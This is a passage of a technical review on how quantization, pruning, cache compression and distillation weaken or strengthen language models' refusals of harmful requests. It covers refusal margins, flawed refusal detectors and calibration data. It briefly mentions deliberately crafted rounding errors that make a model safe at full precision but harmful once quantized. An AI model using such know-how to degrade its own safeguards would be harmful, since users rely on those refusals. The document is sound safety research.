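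Here $n$ is the number of prompts of each kind, $d$ is the length of the activation vector, and $\rho$ is the distance between the harmful and harmless averages divided by the spread within each group. Without these numbers, a reader can't tell whether 0.97 or even 0.996 means that the direction did not change.

Varshney applied the test to Qwen2.5-1.5B with 89 prompts of each kind. At 8 bits, the similarity to the original direction was 0.9999. At 4 bits it was 0.965, while two estimates within the 4-bit model agreed at 0.980 on average. The gap was more than twice the typical variation between such estimates, so the direction had probably rotated slightly. The test covered one small model, and the quantization was simulated.

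Activations can also shift along a direction while the direction itself stays the same. In an artificial example, Varshney shifted all of a detector's scores by the same amount. The detector still ranked harmful inputs above harmless ones as well as before, but its accuracy at a fixed threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%. If quantization shifts refusal scores in this way, a model could stop refusing many harmful requests even though its refusal direction and its ranking of prompts are unchanged.

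### Refusals that the detector missed

Many audits count refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I cannot". Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, examined what happens when the accuracy of that search changes with quantization. If the true refusal rate is $\pi$, and the detector finds a share $s$ of refusals and correctly passes over a share $c$ of other replies, the measured rate is

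$$m = s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests both before and after quantization, and the detector never mistakes another reply for a refusal. If the quantized model words its refusals less predictably, so that the detector finds 80% of them instead of 90%, the refusal rate measured in the audit falls from 72% to 64% even though the true rate hasn't changed.

This could easily happen in practice. Kadadekar found that the models with the largest losses also began their replies in more varied ways. Abbas and colleagues found that a common keyword detector recognised only a third of the refusals in a human-labelled sample. The sample deliberately included known problem cases, such as a model whose curly apostrophes did not match the keyword list, but the detector still found only 60% of refusals when these cases were excluded.

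In eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, 4-bit quantization lowered refusals by an average of 4.7 points, as measured by a corrected detector. Refusals fell significantly in four of the models, by up to 18.5 points, and rose significantly in none. When calibrated against human labels, the increase in harmful compliance was only 2.6 points.

A similar error could create a false difference between common and rare harms. A model might answer a request about an obscure toxin by writing that it does not recognise the name, which a keyword search would not count as a refusal. If quantization made such replies more frequent, refusals of rare harms would seem to fail before refusals of common ones, even though the model gave dangerous help no more often than before.

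### Real rounding error and random error

Any large enough change to the weights might weaken refusal. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested whether the particular pattern of rounding error matters, using three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one setting, the reply already began with compliant words. In the other, the model chose its own opening in reply to 400 adversarial prompts.

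4-bit quantization affected the models differently. With compliant openings, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies from 18.0% to 24.2%. With free openings, it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance from 45.0% to 34.8%. But Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of an attack, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting.

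Kaya then built altered copies of the two affected models. Some contained the real rounding error with its sign reversed. Others contained random errors of the same size, made either by shuffling the real errors within small groups of weights or by drawing new ones from a normal distribution. The table gives the percentage-point change in harmful replies or compliance.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, compliant opening | Llama-3.2-3B, free opening |
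|---|---|---|
| Standard 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Six random errors of the same size, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Real error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| 4-bit AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |

The random errors had an average effect close to zero, while the real error had a clear effect that reversed when the error's sign was reversed. Even at half its real size, the real error lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, although it hardly affected the prediction of ordinary text. So these two shifts came mostly from the specific rounding error, not from its size alone.

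Six random errors are a small sample, though. In Llama, individual errors changed compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, and the three shuffled errors alone averaged nearly half the real effect. The size of the measured effect also depended on who judged the replies. When Kaya labelled Qwen's replies by hand, the estimated increase was 19.4 points instead of 6.2, with a wide margin of error.

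The 8-bit models' overall rates did not change significantly, but the judge's label changed for 3 to 10% of the prompts with compliant openings. About as many replies became safe as became harmful. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found a smaller effect in two models that make classification decisions. One 8-bit format changed about 1% of their answers, while rerunning the original models in the same program changed none. A few lost refusals on rare harms are therefore weak evidence by themselves, since a similar number of replies may have changed from harmful to safe.

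Kaya's results help explain why audits disagree. Kadadekar found that AWQ lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusals of direct requests by 23 points, whereas Kaya's AWQ version of the same model complied with adversarial prompts about as often as the original. The two audits used different prompts and different quantized copies, each with its own rounding error. People can also construct rounding errors deliberately, so that a model behaves safely at full precision and harmfully after quantization.

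### Weakly held refusals

A rival explanation for lost refusals is that those with small margins break first, wherever in the network the model computes them. If $m$ is the refusal margin before quantization, and rounding adds an error $\varepsilon$ with an average of zero and a spread of $\sigma$, the margin afterwards is $m+\varepsilon$. For normally distributed errors, the chance that the decision flips is

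$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. A margin equal to the spread of the error gives a 16% chance of a flip, and a margin three times as large gives about 0.1%.

The same reasoning applies to groups of requests. Suppose the margins in each group are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the model refuses whenever the margin is positive. A group with mean margin $\mu$ then has a refusal rate of $\Phi(\mu)$. Let the mean be 1 for rare harms and 3 for common ones.

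| | Rare harms (mean margin 1) | Common harms (mean margin 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Before quantization | 84% | 99.9% |
| All margins fall by 1 | 50% | 97.7% |
| Random error with a spread of 1 | 76% | 98.3% |
| All margins rise by 1 | 97.7% | Above 99.9% |

The same downward shift from quantization lowers the refusal rate by 34 percentage points for rare harms and about 2 for common harms, even though the calculation does not involve layers. However, the share of requests not refused grows proportionally more for common harms, rising about 17-fold from 0.13% to 2.3%, while for rare harms it about triples, from 16% to 50%.

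The last row is relevant to Kaya's finding that some quantized models refuse more. If rounding raised every margin, the rare group would gain the most refusals. Refusals for rare harms would then be the most sensitive to quantization without being the first to fail. Whether they decreased or increased would depend on the quantized model.

If random errors are equally likely to raise or lower the margin, a request with a positive margin can lose its refusal at most half of the time. The Llama model's refusal rate in Kadadekar's audit fell by 68 points, so it lost well over half of its original refusals. Random error in a single decision can't explain that, so either the margins shifted downwards or the replies had several separate chances to turn from refusal to compliance.

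### Evidence about margins

The most direct evidence comes from Razan and Shivam (2026), whose work Kaya summarises. They compared real 4-bit rounding error with random error, using the margin on the first token of the reply. The refusals that broke were those that had been weakest in the original model. More flips occurred than random error predicted, which fits Kaya's finding that real rounding error can push a model in one direction.

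Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied margins in sixteen models. According to Kaya, they found that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random error, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small classification models, describes the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear.

Shrinking a refusal's margin does not flip the decision by itself, because the margin stays positive, but it leaves less protection against other errors. With a random error of spread 0.5, a refusal with a margin of 1 breaks 2.3% of the time. If quantization first halves that margin, the refusal breaks 16% of the time. A refusal that starts with a margin of 3 would break only about 0.1% of the time after the same halving. If quantization shrank margins for rare harms by a larger factor than those for common harms, rarity would matter in its own right, but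 neither summary includes such a comparison.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested the normal-error formula on reward models, which score replies during training. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the changed decisions had original margins below twice the spread of the error. The formula was less accurate for language models used as judges. For one 4-bit Qwen model, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did, including many with margins of three to five times the spread. So quantization usually, but not always, leaves decisions with large margins unchanged.

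*QuantiBias* applies the same idea to safety. Refusals of openly harmful requests survived as precision fell, while bias in open-ended answers got worse. The paper suggests that safety training gives plain refusals wide margins because it rewards them directly, though it presents this explanation as consistent with the results rather than proven. Refusals of rare harms could have wide margins for the same reason when the request is openly malicious, but the margin is more likely to be narrow when the request is obscure and shows no obvious sign of danger.

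If narrow margins are the cause, a model's mistakes before quantization should predict its new mistakes afterwards. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found this in AI agents that call other programs. At full precision, Gemma-4 invented nonexistent tools in 649 cases, and quantization made that particular problem worse. Qwen-3.6 had only nine cases. Similarly, if a model already answers some requests about a rare harm, some of its other refusals on that topic are probably close to failing.

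None of these studies compares the margins of common and rare harms. Researchers could measure the margins with the refusal score that Weng and colleagues used, pair each rare-harm request with a common-harm request that has the same margin at full precision, then quantize the model and count how many requests in each group it still refuses. If the model still lost more refusals for rare harms, smaller margins could not fully explain the loss. If the difference disappeared, smaller margins would be enough to explain it without appealing to late layers or rare knowledge, though the margins could still be small because these harms were rare in safety training.

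### Rounding the model's working memory

Developers also quantize a model's key-value cache, which stores the vectors that later tokens use to attend to earlier ones. This leaves the weights exact, but the model uses rounded values whenever it attends to the prompt. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured the share of original refusals that changed to compliance under cache quantization in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

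The share of refusals lost varied widely between models. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3%. Llama-3.1 lost only 1.7% at 3 bits, even though its perplexity had risen to 31. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Xu and colleagues attribute such sudden collapses to narrow refusal margins in models that concentrate their safety behaviour in a few places.

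They also rounded the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits and left the rest exact. Layers are counted from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Most sensitive layer | Refusals lost from rounding that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0 | 68.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 1 | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 3 | 34.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 31 | 23.5% |

In three of these four models, the most sensitive layer was near the start, contrary to what the depth version of the hypothesis would suggest. But an early error passes through all the remaining layers, so a sensitive early layer may not be the layer that computes the refusal. In Qwen, the 6-bit cache also damaged much more than refusals. It raised perplexity by a factor of about 1,800, so the model had largely stopped working.

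Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to how rounding treats large and small values. If all the dimensions of a vector share one step size, the dimension with the widest range determines it. For example, a range of 10 gives a 4-bit step of about 0.67. If a refusal signal is in a dimension with a range of only 0.5, that whole range fits inside a single step, and rounding can erase the signal. Giving each dimension its own step size solves this, but it helps little if the refusal signal is in the widest dimensions.

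In principle, this could affect refusals of rare harms more than refusals of common ones. If a model represented a rare danger in dimensions with a small range, a shared step size could erase that signal while leaving the signals for common dangers intact. Whether a signal survived would depend on its size, not its layer. Xu and colleagues did not compare rare topics with common ones.

### Recognising danger at 16, 8 and 4 bits

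A quantized model could stop refusing because it no longer recognises the danger. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silent Alarm* using the Jacobian lens. Just before the reply began, they counted how many of the lens's 100 top-ranked words at each layer related to risk, illegality or refusal. Their score is the chance that a harmful prompt produces more of these words than a harmless prompt that sounds alarming.

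| Model | Score at 16 bits | Fall in score at 8 bits | Fall in score at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | −0.001 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | −0.001 | 0.041 |

Recognition of danger was almost unchanged at 8 bits. At 4 bits it fell noticeably only in the smallest model, which was already the worst at it. The study also included two modified versions of Qwen3-4B, one with its refusal direction removed and one with additional safety training. In four of the six models, the layers that best separated harmful from harmless prompts were nearly the same at 4 bits as at 16, so quantization does not seem to move recognition to different layers.

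In a behavioural test by Prosvirnin and colleagues, none of the six models gave harmful answers more often at 4 bits than at 16. In Qwen3-1.7B, the share of harmful answers fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%. They still describe greater willingness to comply as the main weakness of quantized models, because words related to compliance became relatively more common on dangerous prompts.

The method could miss changes that affect rare harms. Its word list contains only single tokens, so it works poorly for concepts that span several tokens, as the names of obscure substances often do. A model might also recognise that a request is broadly dangerous without identifying the substance, and the score would not distinguish this from a case where the model did identify it.

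### Languages with less training text

Translating a harmful request partly tests the effect of training frequency, because the harm stays the same while the words become more or less common in the training data. In tests, quantization weakened safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English. This fits the idea that rare training material leads to fragile refusals.

Lower margins could produce the same result. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in English and 80% of the same requests in Korean. If the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, their means are about 1.64 and 0.84. If quantization lowers both means by 0.5, the refusal rate falls to 87% in English and 63% in Korean. The drop is about twice as large in Korean, even though the margins shifted by the same amount.

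Comparisons between languages also vary several things at once. A language with less training text usually has fewer safety examples too, so these comparisons can't separate their effects. Tokenizers often split its words into more pieces, and the systems that judge replies may be less accurate in it. The harmful topics may also be common even when the language is rare.

A better comparison would include common and rare harms in both languages. If scarce training text makes refusals fragile, quantization should weaken refusals more for rare harms than for common ones, even within English, and most for rare harms in the less-represented language. Researchers would need to report the margins before quantization for all four groups.

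### Protecting refusals during quantization

If topic $T$ makes up a share $p_T$ of a calibration sample, the error in a layer's output that quantization methods usually try to reduce is

$$\sum_T p_T\,\mathbb E_{x\in T}\lVert Wx-\hat W x\rVert^2$$

where $W$ and $\hat W$ are the original and rounded weights and $x$ is an input to the layer. A topic that never appears has no influence on the result. Singh's sample, for example, consisted of 32 passages from Wikipedia with at most 512 tokens each. It is unlikely to have included a single harmful request, let alone one about an obscure danger.

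Adding harmful requests to the sample should help preserve refusals in general. It would also help preserve refusals of rare harms if they use the same weights and dimensions as refusals of common harms, which seems likely when the wording of a request reveals the danger. It would help less when the danger depends on a rare name. Even then, a few hundred examples of obscure dangers might help more than a larger number of common ones, because most safety datasets already consist mainly of common ones.

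Some safety-aware methods keep the weights that matter most for safety at higher precision. They identify those weights from a set of prompts, so, like calibration, they can miss weights that matter only for harms the prompts don't cover. A method that used only requests about bombs and drugs would protect the shared parts of refusal but could round away any weights that matter only for refusing requests about a rare toxin.

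Xu and colleagues use very few prompts to choose how to protect the cache. They use at least 50 to find the sensitive layers and 20 to choose between keeping those layers at 16 bits and giving small groups of dimensions their own step sizes. The chosen protection recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals and also worked on prompts outside the calibration set. But if rare harms made up 3% of the lost refusals, a method could recover 97% overall without recovering any refusals of rare harms.

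Protecting weights also does not widen the margin by which a model refuses. If a model barely refuses a request involving a rare harm at full precision, even the small quantization errors that remain can change its answer. More safety training on such harms before quantization would address the cause, provided it did not also make the model refuse harmless questions about the same subjects.

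## Weight pruning and refusals

Quantization changes almost every weight slightly, whereas the simplest pruning methods remove some weights and leave the rest unchanged. A behaviour that depends on only a few weights could therefore survive or disappear completely, depending on which weights the method removes. Refusals of rare harms would be especially at risk if pruning tended to remove weights that matter only for rare topics, and one popular method might do this.

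### How pruning methods choose weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* that a small weight can still matter if it multiplies a large input. For example, a weight of 0.2 with an input of 10 adds 2 to the output, while a weight of 0.5 with an input of 1 adds 0.5. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.2 weight first. Such cases are common in large language models, where a few activations are about 100 times larger than the rest.

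Their method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of input $j$'s squared values over every token in a calibration sample. Wanda removes a target share of each output's weights, called the sparsity, starting with the lowest-scoring. The original LLaMA-7B averaged 60.0% on seven general tests. With half of its weights removed, it averaged 54.2% with Wanda and 46.9% with magnitude pruning.

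### Calibration text and rare topics

Sun and colleagues used 128 passages of web text as their calibration sample, so a topic that is rare on the web has little influence on the scores. Suppose an input has size $a$ on a share $p$ of the sample's $N$ tokens and is zero on the others. Then

$$\lVert X_j\rVert_2 = a\sqrt{pN}$$

Suppose one neuron outputs 10 on tokens about an obscure toxin and 0 on all others, while another outputs 0.5 on every token. If one token in 10,000 is about the toxin, a weight attached to the first neuron scores a fifth as much as an equal weight attached to the second, even though it contributes 20 times as much on tokens about the toxin. If the sample never mentions the toxin, the first neuron's weight scores zero and Wanda removes it first.

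No published study appears to have tested this proposed mechanism on rare harms. It requires neurons that respond to very few topics. Yona and colleagues found neurons that responded mainly to one famous person, but an obscure toxin may have no such neuron. Wu and colleagues' pruned models also kept a larger share of obscure facts than of well-known ones, although lucky guesses may explain part of the difference.

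A related experiment shows that calibration text can affect refusals in general. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed half of the weights from two chat models. They calibrated Wanda either on harmful requests paired with refusals or on general instructions with no safety-related examples. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each version did not refuse. The two kinds of prompt were in different formats, so results can be compared only within a column.

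| Version | Llama-2-7B, plain | Llama-2-7B, adversarial | Llama-3-8B, plain | Llama-3-8B, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 17% | 13% | 1% | 4% |
| Wanda, calibrated without safety text | 17% | 24% | 4% | 13% |
| Magnitude pruning | 60% | 35% | Not reported | Not reported |

Calibrating on refusals prevented most of the damage on adversarial prompts. But the calibration and test requests came from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protection extends to topics missing from the calibration text, which is the important question for rare harms.

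Chhabra and Khalili attribute the lost refusals to a change in the refusal direction. In Llama-2-7B, the direction's cosine similarity to the original was 0.351 when pruning was calibrated on refusals and 0.539 when it was calibrated without safety text, compared with 0.996 after quantization. However, the size of the change is a poor guide to how many refusals a model has lost. In both this model and Llama-3-8B, the pruned version whose direction changed more was the safer one. Some of the low similarities also compare directions from different layers or token positions, which could differ even in an unpruned model.

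### Light pruning can increase refusals

*Compressed but Compromised?*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, found that pruning 10 to 30% of a model's weights made it more resistant to adversarial prompts, while heavier pruning made it less resistant. Quantization followed the same pattern, and moderate levels, down to 4 bits, increased resistance.

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found a similar rise and fall. They combined 225 harmful tasks with ten adversarial templates and used Wanda to prune only the attention modules. Llama-2-7B refused more often as sparsity rose to 20%, but its resistance declined at 30% and eventually fell below the original model's. Attention modules hold roughly a third of this model's weights, so pruning 20% of those weights removes only about 7% of the total. Vicuna, which had less safety training, also improved, but Mistral, the least safe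 of the three before pruning, hardly changed.

Hasan and colleagues counted irrelevant and inadequate answers as failures to refuse, so broken text probably does not explain the improvement. They suggest that pruned models attend less to the misleading text around a harmful request. On another collection the effect was tiny. Of its 5,720 prompts, the original model failed to refuse 21, the 20% pruned model 14 and the 30% pruned model 25.

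Results on plain requests are less encouraging, but they don't show a general loss of refusals either. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six models that could run on local devices such as phones or vehicles. They gave each model 100 harmful prompts and reported how many replies changed to or from a refusal, and how many refusals disappeared. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the number of refusals gained.

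| Model | 10% magnitude pruning | 20% magnitude pruning | 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 lost, 11 gained | 14 lost, 10 gained | 5 lost, 16 gained |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 lost, 3 gained | 2 lost, 4 gained | 4 lost, 1 gained |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 9 lost, 9 gained | 10 lost, 12 gained | 10 lost, 12 gained |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 lost, 2 gained | 7 lost, 2 gained | 4 lost, 4 gained |
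| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 lost, 3 gained | 4 lost, 7 gained | 2 lost, 4 gained |
| Mistral-7B | 7 lost, 7 gained | 7 lost, 5 gained | 9 lost, 9 gained |

Across the twelve pruned versions, the models gained slightly more refusals (75) than they lost (72). The largest net loss was 5 refusals, in Qwen2.5-7B at 20% sparsity. Li, Huang and colleagues nevertheless emphasise the losses and conclude that compression systematically weakens safety. The refusal detector was also crude. It counted any reply containing words such as "dangerous" or "illegal" as a refusal, so a harmful answer with a warning would count as safe.

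Pruning could still have reduced refusals for rare harms, because these totals aren't split by topic. Someone could check this by sorting the 100 prompts by topic, but no version lost more than 14 refusals, which would be too few for a firm answer.

### From 30% to 50% sparsity

Heavier pruning reduces refusals, but it also makes replies less coherent. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in LLaVA-1.6-13B, a model that accepts pictures and text. The researchers built 420 pairs of harmful and harmless inputs and had another model judge whether each reply to a harmful input was a refusal and whether it was coherent. The last column adds the two kinds of refusal.

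| Version | Coherent refusals | Incoherent refusals | Other replies | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 39.0% |
| Wanda, 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Wanda, 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 37.7% |
| Wanda, 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 35.5% |
| Wanda, 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 44.0% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 35.8% |

The original model's refusal rate is low partly because 150 of the harmful inputs paired a disturbing picture with a neutral question. The model usually described the picture, which counted as compliance.

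Elluru and colleagues describe a sharp transition between 30% and 50% sparsity, where incoherent replies rose from 3.8% to 22.0%. Coherent refusals did not change as sharply. They fell by 3.9 points between 20% and 30% sparsity and by 9.7 points between 30% and 50%, a range twice as wide, so the decline was only slightly faster. Elluru and colleagues did not test 40% sparsity, so the exact location of the transition is unknown.

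Quantization was the better choice for this model because it cut weight storage by about three-quarters and still preserved more coherent refusals than 30% pruning. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) also found that 4-bit models mostly kept their trustworthiness, while models pruned to 50% sparsity did not.

The threshold varies by model and test. Llama-2-7B became less resistant at 30% sparsity in its attention modules alone, yet Chhabra and Khalili's versions of the same model, pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda, refused plain requests almost as often as the original. LLaVA refused a few fewer requests even at 10% sparsity.

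Wanda removed the same share of weights from each layer, so pruning did not affect refusals by removing more from the late layers. Refusal did emerge late, however. Measured with the logit lens, the combined probability of refusal words on harmful inputs was 0.05% at layer 12, 1.4% at layer 16 and 19.6% at layer 37 of 40. On harmless inputs, it stayed below 2.5%. This fits Weng and colleagues' results, but it doesn't show that the late layers are more fragile.

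### Pruning the components that seem to matter most

Elluru and colleagues also used activation patching to rank the model's components by their effect on refusal. The projector, which converts the picture into input vectors for the language model, ranked highest. Attention modules in layers 13 to 16 and MLPs in layers 17 and 19 ranked near the top.

They then removed half of the weights in only the 30 highest-ranked components. The model gave coherent refusals to 32.5% of the harmful inputs, compared with an average of 32.6% when they pruned ten random sets of 30 components. Pruning the projector alone left the refusal rate at 35.8%. So the components that seemed critical were no more sensitive to pruning than the others.

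This does not prove that refusal could survive without those components. Wanda kept the higher-scoring half of the weights in each component, which may have been enough to keep it working. The random sets also overlapped with the critical set, since 30 components drawn at random from all 81 would include about 11 of the 30 critical components on average. A stricter test would draw the random sets only from the other 51 and delete the components completely.

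### When broken text looks safe

At 50% sparsity, LLaVA's total refusal rate was 44.0%, compared with 39.0% for the original model. Anyone who did not check the responses for coherence would have concluded that heavy pruning made the model safer.

The same problem affects measures of harmful or toxic text. If a share $b$ of the replies is meaningless and a share $t$ of the remaining ones is harmful, the measured rate of harmful replies is

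$$u = (1-b)\,t$$

Suppose pruning raises $t$ from 20% to 30% but also makes half of the replies meaningless. The measured rate of harmful answers then falls from 20% to 15%, even though the model gives harmful answers more often when it can still write a meaningful reply.

*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) documented this problem in Llama-2 models. As magnitude pruning became severe, toxicity scores and measures of disrespect towards social groups fell almost to zero because the output was no longer language. On tests where the model chose between given answers, which don't require fluent writing, bias stayed the same or got worse with most pruning methods.

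A coherent reply can also be harmless only because the model failed to carry out the request. In *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) rated replies to adversarial prompts for harmfulness on a six-point scale. Removing 25% of the weights changed the average scores by at most 0.22 points and sometimes raised them. Compressing the key-value cache had a much larger effect, reducing one 8-billion-parameter model's average from 2.92 to 0.78, while its accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 46.7% to 20.0%. Across the methods they tested, failed attempts to comply often became more common, but refusals rarely did.

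Yang and colleagues conclude that this pattern is specific to models that reason in writing. Their comparison with ordinary models is less clear, because cache compression also raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of failed attempts on one test from 10.5% to 26.4%. Pruning that removed a model's knowledge of an obscure danger could likewise lower its harmfulness score even though the model had stopped refusing.

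Automatic judges can also err in both directions. In *UniComp* (2026), an evaluation of pruned, quantized and distilled models, one judge labelled an oddly spelled refusal as harmful and some harmful answers in unusual formats as safe. It agreed with human labels only 61.5% of the time on that part of the test.

### Removing weights to make a model safer

Pruning can also increase refusals if the method chooses weights for that purpose. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, collected safe and unsafe replies from the model they wanted to improve. They calculated Wanda's score separately on each set, using only the tokens of the reply, and took the ratio:

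$$I_{ij} = \frac{S^{\text{unsafe}}_{ij}}{S^{\text{safe}}_{ij}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The size of the weight is the same in both scores, so it nearly cancels out. A high ratio therefore means mainly that the weight's input is more active in unsafe replies than in safe ones. The method prunes a tenth of one component at a time and recalculates the scores after each step. It stops after removing about 3% of the model's weights.

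| Version of Mistral-7B | Unsafe-response rate | Harmless prompts refused | Usefulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| 3% removed evenly in one step | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| 3% removed step by step | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

The one-step version looked safer than the original, but it had become almost useless. The step-by-step version still wrote well, and its refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. But it also refused twice as many harmless prompts as the original, so part of the improvement came from refusing more often in general. However, in a Llama-3 model whose later training had weakened its safety, the same method reduced both unsafe responses, from 20.2% to 3.67%, and refusals of harmless prompts, from 43.0% to 24.3%.

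The improvement covered many kinds of harm. On one test, unsafe replies fell from 188 across 11 categories to 9 across 6. This suggests that the removed weights supported harmful answers in general, as Orgad and colleagues also found with a different method. But the categories were broad, such as fraud and malware. A method that learns from a model's own unsafe replies could also miss harms that rarely appear in them.

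### A few weights or many?

Refusal seems fairly widely distributed, at least under ordinary pruning. LLaVA kept most of its refusals after 30% of its weights were removed, and pruning its supposedly critical components did no more damage than pruning random ones. If ordinary refusals depended on a few irreplaceable weights, pruning would probably have caused sudden losses at low sparsity in more of these models.

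Small groups of weights can still have large effects. Si and colleagues greatly changed Mistral's behaviour by removing 3% of its weights, and Chhabra and Khalili cite earlier work that found safety-related components to be sparse. These findings are compatible, because a deliberate search can find influential weights that size-based pruning would mostly leave in place.

Refusals of rare harms could still be fragile, because recognizing an obscure substance might depend on a few weights that Wanda scores near zero. No pruning result separates rare harms from common ones. Hasan and colleagues used five broad categories with 45 tasks in each. Elluru and colleagues covered 38 categories, with about 11 inputs per category, and did not report results by category.

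Researchers could test the calibration mechanism directly by dividing rare dangers into two groups, A and B, with similar refusal margins before pruning. They would prune one copy of the model with calibration text about group A and another with text about group B, keeping the sparsity and the amount of text the same. If calibration protects rare topics, each copy should keep more refusals for the group covered by its calibration text. The text should be harmless passages, such as encyclopedia entries, because examples of refusals could protect the general refusal mechanism and hide the difference between the groups.

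## Distillation and refusals

Pruning and quantization damage a network that already refuses harmful requests, whereas a distilled student model learns from examples. The student may fail to refuse requests involving a rare harm because no example covered it, regardless of which layers refusal depends on.

### Two ways to copy a teacher

In response-based distillation, the teacher writes a reply to each prompt and the student learns to imitate the text. The loss is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, with the teacher's reply as the target. In probability-based distillation, the student also learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token:

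$$\mathcal L_{\text{KD}} = \mathbb E\left[\sum_t\sum_v p(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{q_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ after prompt $x$ and the reply so far, and $q_\theta$ is the student's. Developers often combine this with the ordinary loss $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ on written answers:

$$\mathcal L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{KD}}$$

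The difference matters most when examples are scarce. Suppose a teacher refuses requests on some topic 80% of the time. If the training set contains one written reply to each of five such requests, the chance that at least two of the replies comply is 26%. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities would instead be trained on the 80% preference for refusing in every example. Neither method provides information about how the teacher would respond to a topic that is missing from the set.

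If a share $p_T$ of prompts concerns topic $T$, a random set of $N$ prompts contains $Np_T$ examples on average, and the chance that it contains none is about $e^{-Np_T}$. For a harm that comes up once in 10,000 prompts, a set of 50,000 contains about five examples. A set of 15,000 contains 1.5 on average and has a 22% chance of containing none.

A student may still refuse requests on a topic missing from its distillation data, because refusal training generalises across topics. Many students are also chat models that can already refuse before distillation, so their later behaviour depends on whether distillation preserves those refusals.

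### Distilling on harmless tasks

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested this with three pairs of safety-trained models, each with a student of 2 to 3 billion parameters and a teacher of 7 to 9 billion. They used probability-based distillation with $\alpha=0.5$ on about 15,000 harmless instructions. They trained some students on these instructions in the chat template and others on plain text without the template's special tokens, then ran the safety tests on all the students in the chat template.

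The table gives unsafe-response rates. The last column is for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data without a teacher.

| Student and test | Original | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | Fine-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
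| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

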